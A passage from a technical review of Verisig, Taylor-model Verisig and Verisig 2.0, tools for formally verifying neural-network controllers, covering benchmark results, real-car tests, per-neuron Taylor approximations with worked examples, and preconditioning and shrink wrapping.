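| DDPG | 64 | not verified | – | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 4.7 h | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG | 128 | 0.2 cm | 4.5 h | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
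| DDPG | 128 | not verified | – | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 h | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 2.2 h | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 2.4 h | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 6.4 h | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 5.9 h | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| TD3 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 3.8 h | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Verisig verified ten of these twelve controllers, including all six trained with TD3. These figures replace those in the October 2019 preprint, where Ivanov and colleagues reported proofs for only five of the six TD3 controllers and 9 safe runs out of 10 for each of them in the uncovered hallway.

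Verisig verified every TD3 network with 128 neurons per layer using the widest pieces, but failed to verify one of the DDPG networks with 64, so size alone did not determine whether a proof succeeded. In simulation, DDPG controllers that needed narrower pieces or could not be verified steered the car along very different paths from nearly identical starts. A network this sensitive to its inputs also magnifies the error in the computed sets.

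With 41 rays, Verisig handled a controller with 64 neurons per layer in 100 pieces, which took an average of 3.3 hours each. Two pieces had not finished after 24 hours, so strictly speaking the proof is incomplete. Verification failed for the controller with 41 rays and 128 neurons per layer, and for both controllers with 61 rays.

Most of the verification time went into the plant and the sensor model. Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share at roughly 10 per cent. For the controllers with 21 rays, they measured 8 to 12 per cent with 64 neurons per layer and 17 to 20 per cent with 128. The other closed-loop tools of the time could not represent the LiDAR model. Ivanov's *2020 Benchmark Proposal* offered the task to the developers of those tools as a shared test case, with a simulator and trained controllers.

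### From the model to the real car

Ivanov and colleagues tested each of the twelve controllers ten times in a real hallway with the dimensions assumed in the proofs, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. To check the sensor model separately, they took scans from a stationary car. More than 90 per cent of the unreflected rays came within 5 centimetres of the predicted length.

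In the covered hallway, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance there, but these runs do not show that verified controllers were safer than unverified ones. With only two unverified controllers, the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference. The covered runs do support the narrower claim that the ray model is fairly accurate when there are no reflections.

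Verified controllers could still crash because the proofs cover only the model. Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to LiDAR faults, and some of these faults occurred even when the surfaces were covered. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in only 64 of 100 runs.

The training algorithm mattered more in the uncovered hallway, where TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced this difference in simulation for four of the controllers by removing five random rays around the turn. Two DDPG controllers that had 0 and 4 safe runs out of 10 on the real car were safe in 24 and 51 per cent of the simulations. Two TD3 controllers that each had 9 safe runs out of 10 were safe in 75 and 83 per cent.

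The model can therefore include missing rays, but then the safety property is false for these four controllers, because the simulated crashes are counterexamples. A proof would need a controller that tolerates the faults. Ivanov and colleagues could not train one with the algorithms they used, even though they varied the starting conditions and added noise to the measurements. They suggest convolutional networks or networks with memory, which might fill in a missing ray from its neighbours or from earlier scans.

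The model also leaves out computing time. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports a combined computation and communication delay of about 50 milliseconds for a later car of the same class, whose controller ran on a separate laptop. At 2.4 metres per second, a car travels about 12 centimetres in that time, or 40% of a 0.3-metre safety margin.

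### Short horizons and hand-made pieces

All these proofs cover short, fixed horizons: about 110 control steps for Mountain Car, 30 for the quadrotor and 70 for the racing car. The racing-car proof ends in the second hallway and does not cover the next turn. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues point out that every tool in the 2019 comparison had this limitation. They recommend checking whether the computed sets eventually stop producing new states, in which case a proof would hold for all later times.

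Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, extended the racing-car proofs by dividing the track into segments. They trained a separate controller for each of five kinds of segment: straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. For each kind, they used Verisig to prove that the car gets from every state in an entry region to an exit region without crashing. Every exit region leads into the entry region of the next segment, whatever its kind, so the car can safely complete any sequence of segments, however long. The car's LiDAR readings don't always show which kind of segment it is in. Another network predicts the kind, and the proof has to hold even when the prediction is wrong. This work used only a simulation model of the car.

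Other methods need no time horizon. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a theorem prover to show that a neural controller on a highway avoids collisions with neighbouring cars for an unlimited time.

In the three studies, Ivanov and colleagues also chose the pieces of the starting set by hand. The proofs still hold because the pieces together cover the whole claimed range, but someone has to find widths that work. In the journal paper, they leave an automatic procedure to future work.

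The starting sets also varied only one or two state variables. Mountain Car always starts at rest, only the racing car's sideways position varies, and the quadrotor starts with exactly the right height and velocity. The number of pieces multiplies with each additional uncertain variable. If the quadrotor's six variables each needed four intervals, as its two horizontal positions did, there would be $4^6 = 4{,}096$ pieces instead of 16. At the average of 28 minutes per piece, verifying them would take about 80 days on a single processor core. Taylor-model Verisig later verified the same three tasks faster, in most cases by a factor of about ten, but the pieces were still chosen by hand.

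## Replacing integration with a Taylor polynomial for each neuron

Taylor-model Verisig computes a polynomial for each neuron directly, so Flow\* no longer integrates anything inside the network. Ivanov and colleagues introduced this method in the journal paper they submitted in February 2020 and published that December. Ivanov and colleagues credit the method to that article in the 2021 paper on Verisig 2.0.

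Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan had earlier approximated a whole network by fitting one polynomial to samples of its inputs and outputs. This method needs more samples as the number of inputs grows, which is a problem for a controller with 21 LiDAR measurements. Approximating each neuron separately needs no samples, because the formula of the activation function is known.

### From one layer to the next

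The computation starts from a Taylor model of the measurements. Flow\* already has one, since it represents the plant's reachable states by Taylor models. Each layer then takes five steps:

1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to the incoming Taylor models. This gives a Taylor model of each neuron's pre-activation $z$.
2. Bound each pre-activation by an interval $[a, b]$, using interval arithmetic.
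3. Expand the activation function around the midpoint $c$ of that interval, up to a chosen order $k$.
4. Bound the error of this expansion on $[a, b]$ with Taylor's theorem. The polynomial and the error bound form a Taylor model of the activation function.
5. Substitute the Taylor model from step 1 for $z$. The result is a Taylor model of the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as its input.

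A linear last layer needs only step 1. For the sigmoid, Taylor's theorem states that

$$\sigma(z) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\sigma^{(j)}(c)}{j!}\,(z-c)^j + \frac{\sigma^{(k+1)}(\xi)}{(k+1)!}\,(z-c)^{k+1}$$

for some $\xi$ between $c$ and $z$. Nobody knows $\xi$, but a bound on the derivative $\sigma^{(k+1)}$ over the whole interval covers every possibility.

Step 2 uses interval arithmetic, which loses dependencies between variables, but only to find the range over which the error bound must hold. The neuron's output is still a polynomial in the starting state, so an interval that is somewhat too wide makes the remainder a little larger but does not lose the relation between the control input and the plant's state.

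The neuron integrated by hand earlier, with $z \in [0.9, 1.4]$, shows the gain. One full-length integration step with a cubic polynomial left a remainder of about $[-0.032, 0.037]$. Expanding the sigmoid to second order around $c = 1.15$ gives

$$0.7595 + 0.1827\,(z - 1.15) - 0.0474\,(z - 1.15)^2$$

with a remainder of about $[-0.00005, 0.00013]$, which is roughly 400 times narrower. Shorter integration steps would also have reduced the remainder, but at a higher cost. Taylor's theorem provides a valid remainder immediately, without trial and error.

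The new expansion is also more accurate because it is centred on the pre-activations that can occur. The integration always starts from $\sigma(0)$, so it needs several steps to reach a large pre-activation. The accuracy of an expansion around the midpoint depends mainly on the width of the interval, so a neuron whose pre-activation lies between 9.9 and 10.1 is now easy to approximate.

### Derivatives from a table of integers

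The sigmoid's differential equation remains useful, because it makes every derivative a polynomial in the sigmoid's own value. Write $s = \sigma(z)$. Since $s' = s(1-s)$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,s^a(1-s)^b = a\,s^a(1-s)^{b+1} - b\,s^{a+1}(1-s)^b.$$

Starting from $s(1-s)$ and applying this rule repeatedly, we get

$$\sigma'' = s(1-s)^2 - s^2(1-s),$$

$$\sigma''' = s(1-s)^3 - 4s^2(1-s)^2 + s^3(1-s),$$

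$$\sigma^{(4)} = s(1-s)^4 - 11s^2(1-s)^3 + 11s^3(1-s)^2 - s^4(1-s).$$

Apart from their signs, the coefficients 1, 1, then 1, 4, 1, then 1, 11, 11, 1 are the Eulerian numbers. The Eulerian number $\left\langle {n \atop k} \right\rangle$ counts the orderings of $1, \dots, n$ in which exactly $k$ entries have a larger number immediately after them. Of the six orderings of 1, 2, 3, for example, 3-2-1 has no such entry, 1-2-3 has two, and the other four have one each. The general formula is

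$$\sigma^{(n)} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (-1)^k \left\langle {n \atop k} \right\rangle s^{k+1}(1-s)^{n-k}.$$

Rządkowski, Głażewska and Sawińska (2014), in *A new approach to the logistic function with some applications*, state it for every function that satisfies $u' = r\,(u - u_1)(u - u_2)$:

$$u^{(n)} = r^n \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \left\langle {n \atop k} \right\rangle (u-u_1)^{k+1}(u-u_2)^{n-k}.$$

The sigmoid has $r = -1$, $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 1$. For tanh, $r = -1$, $u_1 = -1$ and $u_2 = 1$, so the same integers work for both functions. The integers do not depend on the network, so Ivanov and colleagues compute them in advance and look them up in a table. Once the tool has evaluated $\sigma(c)$, it needs only multiplications and additions to find all the derivatives at $c$.

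Step 4 also requires the largest and smallest values of $\sigma^{(k+1)}$ on the interval. These occur either at an endpoint or at a point where the next derivative is zero. For example, Rządkowski and colleagues show that the fourth derivative is zero only where $s$ equals $\frac12$ or $\frac12 \pm \frac{\sqrt6}{6}$, that is, at $z = 0$ and $z \approx \pm 2.29$. To bound the third derivative, we therefore check the endpoints and whichever of these three points lie in the interval. According to Ivanov and colleagues, such points can be found analytically for derivatives up to the fourth, so polynomials up to order 3 need no numerical search. They add that a numerical method can provide conservative bounds for higher derivatives.

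### A neuron worked out in full

The journal paper has an example with two state variables, $x_1 \in [0, 0.1]$ and $x_2 \in [-0.1, 0.5]$, and one measurement with the Taylor model

$$y = 2x_1^2 + 3x_2^2 - 0.4\,x_1x_2 + x_1 + [-0.01, 0.01].$$

The measurement $y$ enters a single neuron, $\sigma(0.2y + 0.1)$. Interval arithmetic bounds each term of $y$ separately. The two squared terms add at most 0.02 and 0.75, the mixed term lies between −0.02 and 0.004, and $x_1$ adds at most 0.1. Adding the remainder gives $y \in [-0.03, 0.884]$.

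The true range of this Taylor model is slightly narrower, from −0.01 to 0.86. The pre-activation $z = 0.2y + 0.1$ then lies in $[0.094, 0.2768]$, an interval with midpoint $c = 0.1854$ and half-width 0.0914. At the midpoint,

$$\sigma(c) = 0.5462, \qquad \sigma'(c) = 0.2479, \qquad \sigma''(c) = -0.0229,$$

so the second-order polynomial is

$$p(z) = 0.5462 + 0.2479\,(z - 0.1854) - 0.01146\,(z - 0.1854)^2.$$

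For the remainder we need the third derivative. The interval contains none of the points 0 and ±2.29, so the third derivative changes monotonically across it:

| Point | $z$ | $\sigma'''(z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.094 | −0.1239 |
| Midpoint | 0.1854 | −0.1208 |
| Right end | 0.2768 | −0.1157 |

To the right of the midpoint, $(z-c)^3$ is positive and the third derivative is at least −0.1208, so the error lies between

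$$-0.1208 \cdot \frac{0.0914^3}{6} \approx -1.54 \cdot 10^{-5}$$

and 0. To the left, $(z-c)^3$ is negative and the error is therefore positive. It is at most $0.1239 \cdot 0.0914^3/6 \approx 1.58 \cdot 10^{-5}$. A valid remainder is $[-1.54, 1.58] \cdot 10^{-5}$, or roughly $\pm 1.6 \cdot 10^{-5}$.

The printed example uses bounds on the third derivative, −0.1208 and −0.1157, that cover only the right half of the interval. Ivanov and colleagues multiply both by $0.0914^3/6$, which gives an error between $-1.54 \cdot 10^{-5}$ and $-1.47 \cdot 10^{-5}$. That range is correct at the right end, but the error is zero at the midpoint and positive to the left of it. They mention that similar bounds hold on the left, so this is probably a shortcut in the example. Anyone who implements the method has to bound both sides.

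The last step substitutes $z = 0.2y + 0.1$ and the Taylor model of $y$. Keeping only terms up to degree 2 in $x_1$ and $x_2$, we obtain

$$0.5250 + 0.0500\,x_1 + 0.0995\,x_1^2 + 0.1499\,x_2^2 - 0.0200\,x_1x_2 + [-0.0009, 0.0005].$$

This remainder is more than 40 times as wide as the one from Taylor's theorem. Most of it comes from the measurement's remainder of ±0.01, which the weight 0.2 and the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25 reduce to ±0.0005. Most of the rest comes from the higher-degree terms that the substitution produces. In this example, the sigmoid's approximation error is negligible compared with the error that the neuron receives from its input.

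### When a higher order helps

In this example, a third-order polynomial would reduce the error of the sigmoid's expansion to at most $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$. Ivanov and colleagues write that a sufficiently high order achieves any desired error. This is true if the half-width of the pre-activation interval is less than $\pi$, but it can be false for wider intervals.

The reason is that the sigmoid's power series converges only within a limited distance of its centre, as described earlier for the integration. *Solutions of fractional logistic equations by Euler's numbers* (2017) gives the series around 0 with the same condition, $t < \pi$. If a pre-activation can lie anywhere in $[-4, 4]$, the midpoint is 0 and the endpoints are more than $\pi$ away, so raising the order increases the error there. For tanh, the half-width limit is $\pi/2$.

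If the Taylor series does not converge over the whole interval, the interval can be narrowed, usually by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces. Narrowing also helps when the series does converge, since halving the width reduces the error of a second-order expansion by a factor of about eight.

### A hybrid automaton without flows

Ivanov and colleagues still describe the network as a hybrid system, with one mode per layer but no continuous dynamics. Each jump applies a reset of the form

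$$p := P_i(W_i\,p + b_i) + I_i,$$

where $P_i$ contains the Taylor polynomials of the layer's neurons and $I_i$ their remainders. The automaton spends no time in the network modes, so it no longer needs the artificial clock or the proxy equations. The network connects to the plant in the same way as before, and the implementation builds on Flow\*.

Unlike the original automaton, this one does not reproduce the network exactly. A reset with a remainder permits a range of values that always includes the network's true output, so proofs remain valid. The resets also depend on the analysis, since $P_i$ and $I_i$ are valid only for the pre-activation intervals at the current control sample. The tool has to compute new ones at each sample, so unlike the original Verisig, it cannot write out the whole automaton before Flow\* starts.

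### The adaptive cruise control benchmark

To compare the two versions, Ivanov and colleagues used Mountain Car, the quadrotor, the racing car and a fourth task, adaptive cruise control. The background section described its safety property, a minimum gap to a braking vehicle for 5 seconds. Each vehicle has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $\gamma$, which obey

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = \gamma, \qquad \dot\gamma = -2\gamma + 2a - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

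Here $a$ is the commanded acceleration. The vehicle in front brakes with $a = -2$, and the network sets $a$ for the follower. The network takes five inputs: the target speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the follower's speed, the distance between the vehicles and their relative speed. It has three hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons each and a linear output.

The front vehicle starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road, moving at 32 to 32.05 metres per second. The follower starts between 10 and 11 metres, moving at 30 to 30.05 metres per second. Ivanov and colleagues divided the front vehicle's position range into 20 one-metre subsets and verified all of them.

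The property leaves a lot of room for approximation error. In the model, the front vehicle slows to about 22.8 metres per second and covers about 139 metres in 5 seconds. The follower hardly slows down and covers about 150 metres. The smallest starting gap of 79 metres therefore shrinks to about 68 metres, while the required distance is about 52 metres. In the Verisig 2.0 paper, Ivanov and colleagues replaced this property with a much stricter one, which Taylor-model Verisig could not prove. It requires the two final speeds to lie in windows only 0.06 and 0.14 metres per second wide.

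The proofs also cover narrower ranges of speed than the original benchmark. In the 2019 tool comparison, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues let each starting speed vary by 0.2 metres per second, compared with 0.05 in the proofs, which makes the set of speed combinations 16 times as large. The difference matters because Ivanov and colleagues found that uncertainty in speed enlarged the computed sets much more than uncertainty in position, even though the true reachable sets changed little. They conclude that it is better to divide the starting set more finely along some variables than to divide it evenly.

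### Running times against the original Verisig

Both versions verified the same properties, and Taylor-model Verisig was faster in every case. The times are for one piece of the starting set.

| Task | Original Verisig | Taylor-model Verisig |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | more than 10 minutes for most pieces | about half a minute for most pieces |
| Adaptive cruise control | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
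| Racing car | more than a day for some pieces | under an hour |
| Quadrotor | slower, by a smaller factor | faster, by a smaller factor |

For all 20 subsets of the cruise control task, this reduces the total from more than a week to about eight hours. The times for these subsets were all similar because the plant has only one mode. In Mountain Car, the pieces at the right end of the starting range took much longer than the others with both versions, because of the extra branch at the left position limit. (The printed list of pieces omits the starts between −0.415 and −0.41. The 2019 proof covered them, so this is probably a misprint.)

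The quadrotor's speedup was smaller because a larger share of its running time is spent analysing the plant, which both versions do in the same way. If the plant analysis took half the original time, for instance, reducing the network analysis time to zero would only double the speed.

By this reasoning, verification of the racing car should have sped up very little. Ivanov and colleagues had earlier found that the network accounted for only 8 to 12 per cent of the running time for controllers of this size, so removing the integration alone could not save more than that. They do not explain the larger speedup. Smaller remainders may have led to smaller sets of car states, so that fewer LiDAR rays could hit either of two walls and Flow\* had fewer branches to follow.

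The size of the gain on this task is also uncertain. In the Verisig 2.0 paper, Ivanov and colleagues timed Taylor-model Verisig again on a racing-car piece of the same width and report that it took 52,021 seconds (about 14 hours) instead of less than one hour. The newer paper lists a small range for the car's starting speed, which may have made the test harder. Mountain Car took 33 seconds, consistent with the earlier result.

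### Comparison with NNV

Ivanov and colleagues also compared Taylor-model Verisig with NNV, a Matlab toolbox that propagates star sets through the network. A star set contains every point reached by adding a weighted sum of fixed vectors to a centre, where the weights satisfy linear constraints. It can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly, but can only approximate that of a sigmoid or tanh network. NNV uses CORA for the plant and did not support plants with several modes, so they compared the tools only on cruise control, one of the four tasks.

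They used steps of 0.005 seconds in Flow\* and 0.001 seconds in CORA so that both tools had roughly similar running times. For the subset with the front vehicle between 90 and 91 metres, NNV's reachable set was more than three times as large as Verisig's at the end of the 5 seconds. When they widened the subset to 90 to 92 metres, NNV's set was twice as large as Verisig's. Both tools had large approximation errors by then, partly because the true reachable sets first contract and later expand again, which is hard to track closely.

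Verisig took 50 to 100 per cent longer per subset, which could have favoured it, but Ivanov and colleagues report that no other settings they tried made NNV's sets significantly tighter. They think the difference in tightness probably comes from how the tools connect the network to the plant. Verisig analyses one hybrid system and passes Taylor models from plant to network and back. NNV converts between star sets for the network and polytopes for the plant at every control sample, and each conversion can add error.

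## Verisig 2.0: limiting error growth by preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Taylor-model Verisig approximates each activation function so closely that most of the error in a neuron's output comes from the remainder of its input. These remainders grow from layer to layer and from one control sample to the next, until the computed sets are too large for a proof. Verisig 2.0 keeps the same polynomial for each neuron and adds two techniques to limit this growth. Preconditioning rotates the coordinates before the tool evaluates a layer's activation functions. Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model that has a large remainder with one that covers a slightly larger set and has no remainder.

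### How a remainder passes through a neuron

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has the Taylor model $(p, I)$, so that its true value is $p + e$ for some unknown error $e \in I$. The tool expands the sigmoid to second order around a point $a$, with an approximation error in $I_\sigma$. Substituting $p + e$ and separating the terms that contain $e$ gives the polynomial

$$\sigma(a) + \sigma'(a)\,(p - a) + \tfrac12\sigma''(a)\,(p-a)^2$$

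and the remainder

$$\sigma'(a)\,I + \sigma''(a)\left(B(p-a)\,I + \tfrac12 I^2\right) + I_\sigma,$$

where $B$ again stands for an interval bound. The slope $\sigma'(a)$ scales the incoming error, the middle term allows for the slope changing across the range of $p$, and $I_\sigma$ is the only error that the neuron adds itself.

Ivanov and colleagues write the same result in powers of $p$. Multiplying out the expansion gives

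$$\tfrac12\sigma''(a)\,p^2 + (\sigma'(a) - a\,\sigma''(a))\,p + \sigma(a) - a\,\sigma'(a) + \tfrac12 a^2\sigma''(a)$$

with the remainder

$$\sigma''(a)\left(B(p)\,I + \tfrac12 I^2\right) + (\sigma'(a) - a\,\sigma''(a))\,I + I_\sigma.$$

The formulas printed in their example have $\sigma''(a)\,p^2$ and $\sigma''(a)\,(2B(p)\,I + I^2)$ instead, so both quadratic terms lack a factor of one half. At $p = a$, the polynomial should equal $\sigma(a)$, but the printed one equals $\sigma(a) + \frac12 a^2\sigma''(a)$, which for $a = 1$ is 0.686 instead of 0.731. Doubling the remainder's quadratic term would only make the remainder too wide, but a wrong polynomial could invalidate a proof. The expansion they start from contains the one half, so the slip is probably in the write-up and not in the tool.

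The two ways of writing the remainder are not equally good. Take the pre-activation

$$z_1 = 1 + 0.4\,x_1 + 0.01\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_1x_2 + [-0.01, 0.01], \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1],$$

and expand around $a = 1$, where $\sigma' = 0.197$ and $\sigma'' = -0.091$. Leaving out $I_\sigma$, the first form gives a remainder of about ±0.0024 and the second about ±0.0042. The second is wider because interval arithmetic treats $\sigma''(a)\,B(p)\,I$ and $-a\,\sigma''(a)\,I$ as unrelated, although they contain the same error and largely cancel.

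The next layer adds up the weighted remainders of all the neurons that feed it. If 20 neurons each have a remainder of ±0.0024 and the weights have magnitude 0.5, the next pre-activation has a remainder of ±0.024, more than twice what the first layer received. A sigmoid neuron then reduces the error at least fourfold because its slope never exceeds 0.25, but a tanh neuron's slope can reach 1, so it may not reduce the error at all.

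### Rotating the coordinates

Kyoko Makino and Martin Berz invented preconditioning to stabilise the integration of differential equations with Taylor models. *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases* (Bünger, 2021) reviews several types, including the QR preconditioning that Verisig 2.0 uses.

In the rotating system used earlier to explain the wrapping effect, an axis-aligned box grew with every turn. Preconditioning can avoid this growth by storing the set as $c + Qw$, where the vector $w$ ranges over a box and $Q$ is an orthonormal matrix, whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying by such a matrix rotates or reflects a set without changing lengths. Each turn therefore changes only $Q$, and the box for $w$ stays the same size.

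To apply this to a layer, Verisig 2.0 writes the vector of pre-activations as

$$z = c + Mx + N(x) + I,$$

where $c$ holds the constants, $Mx$ the linear terms, $N(x)$ the terms of higher degree, and $I$ the remainders. The variables $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, so their higher powers never exceed 1 in size. Ivanov and colleagues argue that the linear terms therefore contribute most of the overestimation, and choose the rotation from $M$ alone. Every matrix can be factored as $M = QR$, where $Q$ is orthonormal and $R$ is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal). Because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix,

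$$z = c + Qw, \qquad w = Rx + Q^\top N(x) + Q^\top I.$$

For example, let a second neuron have the pre-activation

$$z_2 = 0.5 + 0.3\,x_1 + 0.07\,x_2 + 0.02\,x_1x_2 + [-0.01, 0.01].$$

Together with $z_1$, this gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.01 \\ 0.3 & 0.07 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix} = QR.$$

The linear terms of the two pre-activations describe a long, thin parallelogram of area 0.10. The smallest axis-aligned box around it has sides of 0.82 and 0.74 and an area of 0.61. In the rotated coordinates $w$, the box has sides of 1.1 and 0.1 and an area of 0.11.

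### The published algorithm, line by line

The algorithm takes a vector of Taylor models for the measurements and returns one for the network's output.

1. Line 1 takes the measurements as the output of "layer 0".
2. Line 2 starts a loop over the layers.
3. Line 3 applies the layer's weights and biases. In the example, this produces $z_1$ and $z_2$.
4. Line 4 splits the result into an outer part, $c + Qw$, which has no remainder, and an inner part. Here the inner part is $w_1 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 + 0.02\,x_1x_2 + [-0.014, 0.014]$ and $w_2 = 0.05\,x_2 + 0.01\,x_1x_2 + [-0.014, 0.014]$.
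5. Line 5 approximates the activation functions on the outer part. The first neuron has $z_1 = 1 + 0.8\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_2$, so its polynomial is $0.731 + 0.197\,(0.8\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_2) - 0.045\,(0.8\,w_1 - 0.6\,w_2)^2$.
6. Line 6 substitutes the inner part for $w$. This returns a polynomial in $x_1$ and $x_2$, approximately $0.731 + 0.079\,x_1 + 0.002\,x_2 - 0.007\,x_1^2 + 0.002\,x_1x_2$, and a new remainder.
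7. Line 7 closes the loop, and line 8 returns the Taylor models of the last layer.

The substitution in line 6 is valid only if the error bound from line 5 holds for every pre-activation that the inner part can produce. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, give an example where this condition fails. They substitute a Taylor model of $\cos x$ into one of $e^x$ whose error bound holds only up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $x = 0$ the cosine is 1, so the result should enclose $e \approx 2.718$, but the computed interval is $[2.339, 2.662]$.

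As printed, line 6 also has a problem with the remainder. Line 4 gives the inner part the remainder $Q^\top I$, but line 6 uses $I$. In the example, the errors could be 0.01 in both pre-activations. In the rotated coordinates this is the point $(0.014, 0.002)$, which lies outside the box $I = [-0.01, 0.01]^2$, so the result might fail to contain the true output. The remainder has to be $Q^\top I$, as in line 4. (Line 6 also moves the constants to the inner part, as $Q^\top c$. That changes nothing, because multiplying by $Q$ gives $c$ again.)

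### What the rotation gains within one layer

Ivanov and colleagues expect the gain to come from the term $B(p)$ in the neuron's remainder. They argue that interval bounds put a box around the whole input set, which fits badly unless the set is a box. But each neuron depends on only one pre-activation, and interval arithmetic already bounds the linear terms of a single pre-activation exactly. The linear terms of $z_1$ contribute ±0.41. Computing their contribution from the separate ranges of $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives $0.8 \cdot 0.55 + 0.6 \cdot 0.05$, or ±0.47.

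The inherited remainder also grows. It starts as a box of ±0.01 along the original axes. Line 4 encloses that box in a rotated box of ±0.014, and line 6 rotates it back and encloses it again, giving ±0.0196. In this example, the technique therefore causes the wrapping effect it is meant to reduce, once at each enclosure. After multiplication by the slope, the remainder contributes ±0.0039 to the first neuron's output instead of ±0.0020.

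Integrators for differential equations benefit from preconditioning because they stay in the rotated coordinates between steps, whereas the published algorithm returns to the original variables after every layer. Ivanov and colleagues considered keeping the layers as an unexpanded chain of Taylor models, but judged that the benefit would decrease after the first layer because the innermost Taylor model contains most of the variation. The implementation may also handle remainders more tightly than the published algorithm does.

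Ivanov and colleagues report no runs with only one of the two techniques switched on, so their experiments don't show how much preconditioning contributes. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a rival tool, states that composing Taylor models often causes overestimation even with preconditioning and shrink wrapping.

### Shrink wrapping

An example shows why shrink wrapping helps. Suppose the state of the stable loop from the background section has the Taylor model $x_0 + [-0.01, 0.01]$ with $x_0 \in [-1, 1]$. The polynomial part halves every period, but interval arithmetic still makes the remainder grow. After ten periods, the polynomial contributes ±0.001 and the remainder ±0.58.

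If the Taylor model at the start is instead $1.01\,x_0$, which has the same range and no remainder, the state after ten periods is $1.01\,x_0/1024$, and the computed range is ±0.001. The error is still included, but as part of the polynomial, so the tool can account for the feedback cancelling it.

With several state variables, the new Taylor models have to enclose a set that may have a complicated shape. The established method multiplies the Taylor models by $M^{-1}$, so that the linear terms become the identity matrix, and then enlarges the polynomial part until it absorbs the remainder. Ivanov and colleagues instead enclose the state in an axis-aligned box and start again from that box. This rule is much simpler, and in their initial experiments it was no less precise.

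Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, which extends Verisig to another kind of controller, state this rule exactly. If interval arithmetic bounds the $i$-th state variable by $[a_i, b_i]$, its new Taylor model is

$$\frac{a_i + b_i}{2} + \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\,x_i, \qquad x_i \in [-1, 1],$$

with no remainder. The 2021 paper has only the shorthand $c + \mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{q})$, where $\mathbf{q}$ stands for the interval bounds. Taken literally, the shorthand keeps the old constant term $c$, which isn't always the midpoint of the range. For $x_1^2$ on $[-1, 1]$, for example, the constant term is 0 and the midpoint 0.5.

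Every conversion loses information, so Verisig 2.0 converts only when the remainder is larger than $10^{-6}$ and also makes up more than 1 per cent of the Taylor model's total range. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ from the preconditioning example were the two state variables of a plant. Their ranges are $1 \pm 0.43$ and $0.5 \pm 0.40$, and the remainders make up 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of them, so the tool would convert them to

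$$1 + 0.43\,x_1, \qquad 0.5 + 0.40\,x_2.$$

This conversion discards the relation between the two variables. Before it, when the first variable was 1.4, the second had to lie between about 0.7 and 0.9. Afterwards, the second can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the set has about five times its former area. The conversion also removes the dependence on the original starting states, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ now stand for positions in the new box. The relation between state and control input remains, because the network's next output is again a polynomial in $x_1$ and $x_2$.

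The rule therefore suits plants whose state variables are few or only loosely related. Le and colleagues write that box shrink wrapping helps only in low dimensions, because it tends to add a large error in high ones. Their controllers compute each command by several steps of gradient descent on a cost function, and the planned future commands become additional state variables. For these they use a variant that keeps the polynomial $p_i$ and gives its remainder $[a_i, b_i]$ a variable $z_i \in [-1, 1]$ of its own:

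$$p_i + \frac{a_i + b_i}{2} + \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\,z_i.$$

The range stays the same and no relation between variables is lost, but the polynomials have more variables. To limit the number of variables, the tool must move the terms that contain $z_i$ back into a remainder before it adds new variables.

Huang and colleagues observed that Verisig 2.0 can fail badly on larger plants. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it took more than five hours for three control steps, and at the fourth the remainders of the network's output had reached $10^{15}$.

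### The ten benchmarks

Ivanov and colleagues tested the tool on ten control tasks with 17 networks in total. Five tasks, B1 to B5, use small artificial plants with two or three state variables, and Tora is an oscillator with four. The others are adaptive cruise control, Mountain Car, the quadrotor that imitates a model predictive controller, and the racing car. The tool has to prove that the racing car doesn't crash and that the system in each of the other nine tasks reaches a goal region from every starting state.

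Each of these times is for a single small starting set. In B4, for example, every state variable starts in a range 0.02 wide, and the quadrotor starts in one of the 16 squares from the earlier proofs.

ReachNN\* approximates the whole network by Bernstein polynomials fitted to samples of its inputs and outputs, and runs on a graphics processor. The Verisig column gives results for the older version, which Ivanov and colleagues used as a baseline. In the table, "2 × 20" means two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and all times are in seconds.

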